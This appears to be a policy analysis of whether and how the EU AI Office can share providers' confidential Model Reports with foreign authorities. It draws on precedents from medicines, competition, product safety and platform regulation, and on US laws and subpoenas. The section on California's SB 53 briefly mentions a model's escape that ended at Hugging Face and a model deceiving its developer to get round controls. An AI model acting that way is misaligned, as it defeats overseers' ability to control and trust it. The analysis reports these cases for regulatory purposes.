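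Neither side appears to publish the number of files it shares, and no leak through the exchange is publicly known. But in late 2020, hackers broke into the EMA's own systems, and documents about Covid-19 vaccines later appeared online, some of them altered. The 2017 statements do not set a cybersecurity standard. That would be a serious omission in an arrangement on AI models, where theft by a foreign intelligence service is more likely than a leak by a careless official.

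### Competition cases

EU competition law has no equivalent of Article 78(5). Under the general rule, quoted in the European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework on Competition* (2026), the Commission may not communicate business secrets or other confidential information from its investigations. To share such material with a foreign authority, the Commission needs the company's consent or an international agreement that permits the transfer.

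The agreement with the US does not permit the sharing of confidential information. Under the September 1991 text, published on the US Department of Justice's website, officials meet at least twice a year and tell each other about relevant cases. But neither side has to supply information that its own law protects, and the agreement doesn't change either side's law. In 1994, while seeking proper approval for the agreement after losing in court, the Commission already had in mind a more ambitious version that might cover confidential information (European Commission's *COM (94) 430 final*, 1994). More than 30 years later, the two sides still have no such agreement.

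#### Waivers

In practice, the authorities ask companies for a waiver, which is consent for one authority to pass a company's confidential information to another. The Commission must get a waiver before it shares confidential information about a merger with an authority outside the European Economic Area, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The FTC's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality (as to European Commission)*, an American form for merging companies, lets officials share both a company's confidential papers and their own internal analyses of them.

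Without a waiver, officials can still discuss public information, and they share information mostly by talking, according to the International Competition Network's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019).

Two companies that want to merge need approval, often from several authorities at once, and would like the decisions to be quick and consistent. They are free to refuse waivers that would let the authorities share their information with each other. But Freshfields, a law firm, writes that authorities on both sides of the Channel routinely ask for waivers and that businesses have found it hard to resist. *Withholding waivers on international information sharing in M&A is 'big mistake'* (Crofts and Fortes, 2024) quotes a Commission official's warning to companies that refuse.

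The Californian developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Office has less to offer in return for a waiver. The developer could also send the Model Report to a foreign authority itself, so a waiver would be most useful for sharing the Office's own analysis of the report, which the developer cannot send. A waiver would probably also solve the problem that the UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, because the Commission would rely on the developer's consent instead of Article 78(5). That consent would cover only the developer's own secrets, so the Commission might still have to withhold the samples on growing a virus for reasons of public security.

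#### The Swiss agreement

The EU's agreement with Switzerland was the first to let the Commission exchange evidence with a foreign competition authority, according to the European Commission's *Competition*. The two sides finished negotiating in December 2011 after ten rounds and signed the agreement in May 2013. The Council gave its final approval in October 2014 (Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 October 2014 on the conclusion of an Agreement*, 2014), and the agreement took effect on 1 December 2014. At the same pace, an AI agreement would take effect three years after negotiations ended, and the developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

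The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2012) explains why the Commission wanted its agreement with Switzerland to go further than those with the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Commission regarded the need for waivers as the main weakness of those earlier agreements, especially in cartel cases, because a cartel member has little reason to help a second authority fine it. It considered Switzerland suitable because the two sides had very similar competition rules, investigative powers, penalties and rights for the accused, and it was satisfied that Swiss secrecy rules were comparable to its own.

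Under the agreement's text, officials may discuss confidential evidence fairly freely, but handing over documents without the company's consent is harder:

1. Both authorities must be investigating the same or related conduct.
2. The receiving authority must make a written request that describes its investigation, the legal provisions and, where known, the companies.
3. The other authority must already hold the information, and decides whether to send it.
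4. It may not send what companies supplied when they confessed to a cartel in return for a lower fine, or when they settled a case. Those documents always need consent.
5. It may not send information whose use would violate a company's procedural rights, such as the protection against self-incrimination.

After the transfer, the recipient may use the documents only to enforce its competition law in the same or a related case and for the purpose stated in the request. It may not use them to punish individuals. It must oppose outsiders' requests for disclosure, although it can show the documents to the accused companies and the courts where necessary. If it discloses something by accident, it must inform the other authority at once.

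Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Law Cooperation Agreement EU/Switzerland* (2012) criticised the proposed agreement for letting Swiss officials share information as early as the preliminary investigation, when companies have no access to the file and so cannot tell what might go abroad. Switzerland has since tightened its Cartel Act, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 6 October 1995 on Cartels and other Restraints* (1995). Swiss authorities may send business secrets without consent only if, among other things, the conduct is also illegal in Switzerland and the recipient keeps the data out of criminal and civil proceedings. They must also notify the company and invite its comments before the transfer, whereas the AI Act does not mention any comparable notice.

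No count of the transfers under the agreement appears to be public, and there is no widely known leak.

#### The British agreement

The EU has not extended the Swiss model to the UK. The two signed a competition agreement in February 2026, but DLA Piper (2026) reported in April that neither had ratified it. The agreement requires a company's written consent before the authorities share its confidential information, except where domestic law permits sharing without consent. According to A&L Goodbody's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement is signed*, the Commission's press release states that consent will remain necessary and mentions no exception.

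If the planned digital partnership with the UK copied this wording for AI, the exception might matter more, because Article 78(5) is a domestic law that permits sharing without consent when the other conditions are met. But experience with competition law suggests that the Commission may prefer to ask companies for consent anyway, even when the partner is a neighbour with similar laws.

### Consumer products: China and Canada

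China is the best example of regular sharing with a state that is not an ally. When a national authority in the EU finds a dangerous toy or charger, it can send an alert through the Safety Gate system, formerly called RAPEX. Since 2006, the Commission has used a separate module, RAPEX-China, to exchange information systematically with the Chinese authorities (EUbusiness). China receives information on alerts about unsafe products of Chinese origin that EU countries have detected. The exchange is not described as covering products from other countries, and no known public description mentions trade secrets.

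In 2017, 1,155 of these alerts, or 53% of the total, were about Chinese goods, according to EUbusiness. The total for goods from all countries rose to 4,137 in 2024 (European Commission's *Safety Gate 2025 Report*, 2025). The European Commission's *RAPEX annual report 2016* says the cooperation has helped to trace businesses that trade in unsafe goods and to stop products before they reach Europe. A leak would do little harm because much of an alert is already public, including a photograph of the product and a description of the danger.

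The exchange works because China can act against the factory and the EU cannot. A similar exchange on AI would cover Chinese models, such as the open-weight ones that the EU is testing. If European testers found that one of them readily helped people attack hospitals, they could inform the Cyberspace Administration of China, which could order the developer to fix the next version. The Commission would have to keep such a warning fairly general because, unlike the news that a toy has a loose battery cover, a method of making a model misbehave could also be used against European companies that had already downloaded the model.

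Canada gets more information under its trade agreement with the EU, which lets the two sides set up a reciprocal exchange on product safety. Through this exchange, Canada may receive selected information from the European alert system (Lewik's *Further cooperation between the Parties*). The Commission's justice department and Health Canada concluded an arrangement for this purpose on 13 November 2018, according to Global Affairs Canada's *1st Meeting of the CETA Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2018). The text of the arrangement calls the two sides "Participants", a word that drafters often choose for non-binding documents (Health Canada and the European Commission's *Administrative Arrangement (AA) between the Department of Health of Canada*, 2019).

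The EU and Canadian alert systems now exchange information automatically, including non-public information, according to the European Commission's *Bilateral cooperation*. This exchange is a precedent for using a trade agreement as the legal basis and combining it with a technical text between two departments. However, it covers only consumer goods, and the files are much less sensitive than a Model Report. No leak from the Chinese or the Canadian exchange is publicly known.

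### Online platforms

Online platforms have the most in common with AI models. Many of the companies are American, and the Commission department that includes the AI Office also enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2024, that department signed an administrative arrangement with Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety. It provides for expert meetings, joint training and studies, and sharing good practice on subjects such as age checks and algorithmic transparency. The department later signed a similar arrangement with Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Neither arrangement is known to cover confidential company files.

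The DSA binds the Commission to professional secrecy but has no clause like Article 78(5) of the AI Act. To give Ofcom the unredacted version of X's risk report, the Commission would probably need X's consent or a binding agreement. Britain's Online Safety Act gives Ofcom more freedom to share. It lets Ofcom disclose information to overseas regulators on an official list, which includes the Commission. The recipient may not use the information for another purpose or pass it on without Ofcom's permission or a court order.

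There are no published figures on exchanges under these arrangements and no known leaks. The disputes have been political. The US House Judiciary Committee, which published the Commission's decision against X, has attacked both the DSA and the British act as threats to Americans' free speech. A regulator that shared files on an American AI company could expect similar criticism.

### What would carry over to AI models?

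Much of the drafting would carry over to an arrangement on models, which could take its limits on use from the Swiss agreement, its rule on passing files to other authorities from the FDA commitment, and its duty to notify the company from the Swiss Cartel Act. The FDA commitment's restriction to civil, administrative regulation would be particularly useful, because it would bar the recipient from using a Model Report for intelligence work or military research. The Commission could also restrict each partner to information about its own country's companies, as it does with China. But then the Japanese regulator could never receive the Californian developer's report, even if the hospital attacks had badly affected Japan.

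By analogy with the Swiss rule on confessions, the AI Office should probably also need a company's consent before sharing information the company had no legal duty to supply. Companies would be less open about near misses and weaknesses they had found themselves if the Office could forward these accounts to a foreign prosecutor without consent.

The matching duties of foreign authorities are much harder to reproduce for AI. The FDA inspects drug factories under its own law, and the Swiss authority investigates cartels under rules very similar to the EU's. Both understand the documents they receive and can punish companies for what they find. Even Ofcom has its own powers over the platforms it discusses with the Commission. The British and American AI institutes have no such powers over model developers, and South Korea's science ministry has had them for less than a year.

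The FDA's practice is also hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement that sharing be necessary. The FDA shares trade secrets about factories with authorities that could lawfully get the information themselves, mainly to avoid a second inspection. Under Article 78(5), a recipient's power to get the information itself would count against sharing it. The Commission could argue that sharing is still necessary when a company has no staff or assets in the recipient's country, because the legal power is then of limited use. It would have more trouble justifying a transfer that only saved time, which was the main benefit for medicines.

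Trust would also require each side to assess the other. The FDA spent five years assessing the EU's inspectorates, and Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* puts the number of countries at 28. No foreign body is known to have audited the AI Office's security, and the Office is not known to have audited any foreign body's. Assessing the EU side would be much easier for general-purpose models, because a partner would have to assess only one authority, not 27. But the assessment would have to be stricter than for medicines. A drug company whose manufacturing process leaks may lose money to a competitor, while a leaked method of bypassing a model's safeguards could help criminals in every country where the model is available.

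The most realistic first step is probably a narrow waiver from the developer, which needs no treaty. If the AI Office and a foreign regulator were both investigating the hospital attacks, they could ask for a waiver limited to that incident, leave out the dangerous samples, and promise in writing to use the rest of the information only for the investigation. The developer might well agree, since it would otherwise have to answer the same questions twice.

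## Can foreign governments get the same information without the AI Office?

A company that sends the AI Office a Model Report keeps the original, along with the model, the test data and the internal emails about the release. A foreign government can therefore go to the company instead of the Commission. The conditions in Article 78(5) don't apply then, because the Commission sends nothing.

### Does Article 78 bind the provider?

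Paragraph 1 of the article, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, binds the authorities and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". The natural reading excludes providers, although a provider could be said to apply the Act to its own model. Companies comply with a regulation rather than apply it, and Recital 167, on the European Commission's website, links the confidentiality duty to cooperation between authorities.

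Even on the wider reading, the provider could share its own documents. The duty covers only information "obtained" in carrying out tasks and activities, and the Californian developer did not obtain its Model Report, because its own staff wrote it.

It is less clear whether a developer may share letters from the Commission. If the AI Office sends the developer questions about the hospital attacks, the developer has obtained the letter, and on the wider reading it would have to protect the investigation. But the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 suggests that Article 78 does not restrict what providers disclose. Article 8(10) of that regulation limits the use of documents from the file, and the Commission would have had little need for those limits if Article 78 already prevented providers from disclosing them.

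Those limits protect the French rival's test results but have little effect on the developer's own papers, since the developer has copies from outside the file. The limits also do not mention the preliminary findings, which come before any access to the file, so the developer is probably free to show those to its own government.

Other legal restrictions still apply. A developer's contract with an outside evaluator may forbid sharing the evaluator's report, and EU data protection law limits what the developer can do with the names of officials or victims.

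### What do developers show government testers?

The leading developers already let some governments test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements had new terms. The UK AI Security Institute has similar access, which is also voluntary. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two governments can therefore study the same unreleased model if its developer cooperates.

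A tester has access to the model, which a reader of the Model Report does not. The tester can try new attacks and may find weaknesses that the developer missed. But testing does not reveal where the training data came from, how the company guards the model against theft, or why the company thinks the remaining risks are acceptable. Developers may also tell the institutes some of this, but outsiders cannot easily check because the full agreements do not appear to be public.

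The US government has also asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release, under an executive order of 2 June 2026 described in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order gives the US government an exclusive preview before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

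The AI Office will probably be the first to learn that a model exists, because of the threshold notification, but it may not receive the Model Report until the model is released. If the developer follows the American order, US officials will have had the model for a month by then.

### Can a developer pass on its EU filing?

The developer can also send a foreign government a copy of the Model Report, without a waiver or permission from the AI Office.

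The foreign government has more reason to trust the accuracy of such a copy than that of a report written specially for it, because the original was prepared for a regulator that can fine the developer. But the government cannot tell whether its copy is complete. With the developer's consent, the AI Office could confirm that the copy matches the version on file by comparing their digital fingerprints, which would reveal nothing new about the model.

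A developer has good reasons to hesitate, because the foreign agency might use the report against it and that country's law would decide who else could read it. The developer should keep its protection in the EU if it shares the report in confidence with one agency. But if the agency published the report, the information would no longer be secret and the AI Office would have little left to protect. No developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government the full report it filed with the AI Office.

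### What do California and New York require?

Some American authorities can require information without asking for the EU filing. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Californian developer's model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so SB 53 does not cover it, although the developer must still give the AI Office a Model Report on it.

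If the developer is large enough and its next model uses six times as much computing power, the developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases the model, a transparency report. The table compares what the developer publishes and what it sends to officials with the contents of the EU report.

| Subject | EU Model Report | Published under SB 53 | Sent to Californian officials |
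|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Full assessment and the reasons for release | Summary of the assessment and its results | Regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | At least five from each relevant test | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards | All of them, with known limits | General approach to reducing risk | Not required |
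| Protection against theft | All security measures | General practices for securing unreleased weights | Not required |
| Outside evaluations | Available reports | How far outside evaluators took part | Not required |
| Development plans | Techniques for the next six months that would change the risks | Not required | Not required |

California therefore relies mainly on requiring companies to publish information, which any foreign government can read. A company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its security or the public, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

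The information officials receive privately covers much less than a Model Report, but it includes one item the AI Office cannot be sure of getting. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The Commission's power over such models is disputed, so Californian officials could know more about them than the AI Office does.

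Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrower than the EU's and mostly requires that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk became real. No injuries were reported in the escape that ended at Hugging Face. A similar escape would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

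The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law does not mention foreign regulators, so Japan's government, for example, cannot receive the same files.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its revised text follows California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

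The US federal government may soon receive incident reports directly from developers. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear what law would require this.

### How did Congress obtain the Commission's documents?

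The closest precedent for a foreign government obtaining an EU file through a company comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA). In February 2025, the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies, and later added Reddit and OpenAI. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, believes that EU law makes American companies censor Americans. In a letter to X, the House Judiciary Committee (2025) asked for the company's communications with foreign governments about complying with "foreign censorship laws", and for internal messages discussing them.

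The companies complied, and the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff used their documents in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). By the time of the second report, the committee had received tens of thousands of non-public pages. That report's exhibits include emails with officials, minutes of closed meetings, a confidential TikTok report on the 2024 European elections, and TikTok's December 2024 replies to the Commission's requests for information about the Romanian presidential election. An AI company's answer to a request under Article 91 of the AI Act would be the same kind of document.

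The best-known document the committee has released is the decision to fine X, which it published on 28 January, months before the Commission did. MLex's *Reasons for EU’s €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (2026) reports the committee's statement that it had subpoenaed the document. *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) adds that EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, had asked for the decision three weeks earlier. The Commission was still checking it for confidential material. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to comment on "a company's decision to publish our decision that concerns them".

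That answer implies that the Commission regarded X as the source. X may not have needed much pressure to disclose, since its owner had publicly attacked the fine. The House Judiciary Committee's press release *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) describes the subpoenas as necessary to let companies disclose documents "without interference by foreign governments". Besides compelling disclosure, a subpoena can therefore protect a company that is willing to disclose.

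The publication is well documented, but the committee's conclusions are disputed. In *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the committee's Democratic minority accused the 2025 report of distorting the law. That dispute matters little for confidentiality, because a foreign legislature obtained and published a regulator's correspondence regardless of who is right about censorship.

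The Commission's response also supports the view that such secrecy rules leave companies free to share their own files. Agence Europe's *European Commission considers possible complaint regarding disclosure of its staff’s personal data* reports that in May 2026 the Commission was considering a complaint about its staff's personal data. Virkkunen said that platforms, too, must respect confidentiality rules, but she tied this to data protection law. Regnier said that the Commission expected companies to redact sensitive information and had not made a final decision on a complaint. The Commission is not known to have accused any company of breaching professional secrecy.

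Data protection law would be a weak defence against a foreign government's demand for a Model Report, which may contain few names. A company could black out the names and still hand over every test result.

### Could a subpoena reach a Model Report?

The existing subpoenas do not mention the AI Act, and most of a Model Report has nothing to do with their subject. A description of how a model handles questions about viruses, for example, is hard to present as correspondence about online speech. The section on harmful manipulation fits better, because it may explain which political content a chatbot refuses to write. The subpoenas are also worded fairly broadly and cover compliance with "other government-initiated efforts" as well as censorship laws, according to a letter to Apple from the House Judiciary Committee (2026).

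The committee has treated AI rules as part of its subject before. Its 2025 letter to X cited an earlier staff report on AI and free speech, describing the EU's AI regulations as "censorious". MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025) summarises the OpenAI subpoena as a request about content moderation. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that Jordan was worried about EU, British and Brazilian rules on disinformation and harmful content, including on AI platforms. The subpoena could plausibly cover OpenAI's letters to the AI Office about manipulation.

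In March 2026, Jordan reminded all ten companies that the subpoenas are "continuing in nature", so they also cover later correspondence. After Politico reported that Commission officials had moved to an encrypted app, Jordan added that companies must preserve even messages set to delete automatically. The ten include OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, next on 3 January 2027. The new House could renew them or subpoena Model Reports by name. A company has no general right to withhold trade secrets from Congress, though committees often agree to narrow a request or read sensitive papers in private. As of early December 2026, no Model Report was publicly known to have reached Congress in this way.

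Few other governments could use this route as easily, because most leading developers are American. A Japanese parliamentary committee would have little power over a company that keeps all its files in California.

### When Washington restricts access

A home government can also stop a company from sharing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a few days after Fable 5 launched. Bloomberg reported that the government had barred Anthropic from giving the models to any foreign national. RUSI writes that the company suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance difficulties, presumably because it could not reliably tell who was American.

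American organisations regained access first. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was working with the government to widen access. The White House later lifted the restrictions, including those on customers abroad, after Anthropic agreed to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities (PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*).

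OpenAI accepted a milder restriction at about the same time. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that, at the US government's request, it would at first offer the new models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part. In a memo reported by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

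The evidence for the White House's September request to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute relies more on unnamed sources. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays the details Politico published on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a senior official explained that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and neither company commented.

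When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to certain US organisations, and the British institute's director acknowledged that the institute had no access to it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names the other models involved as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. These were already on sale, so the institute could presumably still test them as a customer, but it had lost the chance to test them before release, when a developer can most easily fix what testers find.

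The reversal is less well documented. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could share new models with the institute again without displeasing the administration. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute is usually said to have lost access for 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld before Politico's report.

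### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait months for access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a limited number of approved partners since June. On 10 September 2026, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Regnier added that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

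Reports give different lengths for the delay mainly because they measure different periods. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which would mean they began in April, before Mythos 5 was released, so the talks presumably started with an earlier version of the model. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 three months before ENISA received it. Even then, ENISA had no access to version 5.1.

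The June directive must have caused some of the delay, since it barred foreign users altogether. But the evidence does not show that the US government caused all of it. The White House lifted the directive well before September, and ENISA had OpenAI's leading model before it had Anthropic's. Security conditions or ordinary bargaining may explain the rest of the delay.

### Can an American order block the AI Office?

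ENISA had to negotiate for voluntary access. The AI Office can demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but an American ban could still prevent it from getting that access. If the ban keeps a new model off the EU market, the Commission may have no power over it. A developer that already sells the model in Europe when the ban takes effect may have to choose between an EU fine and an American penalty.

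Only national security laws can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy of the Model Report, so the legal form of the American measure matters. A binding directive might qualify, but after a mere telephone call from the White House, the Californian developer would still have to give the AI Office the full report. In practice, a company that wants to stay on good terms with the US government may comply with an informal request anyway and accept a dispute with the EU. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of its models at the US government's request.

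### Theft

A government that cannot get the files lawfully may try to steal them. The Commission confirmed two intrusions in early 2026. In January, attackers broke into the system that manages its staff's mobile devices and may have obtained some names and telephone numbers. In March, attackers stole data in an attack on the cloud service that hosts its public websites, though the Commission said its internal systems were not affected. It has not reported losing any AI Act files in either case.

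Developers are probably more attractive targets than the AI Office, because they hold the models themselves. But a thief who broke into the AI Office's files could find descriptions of several companies' defences in one place.
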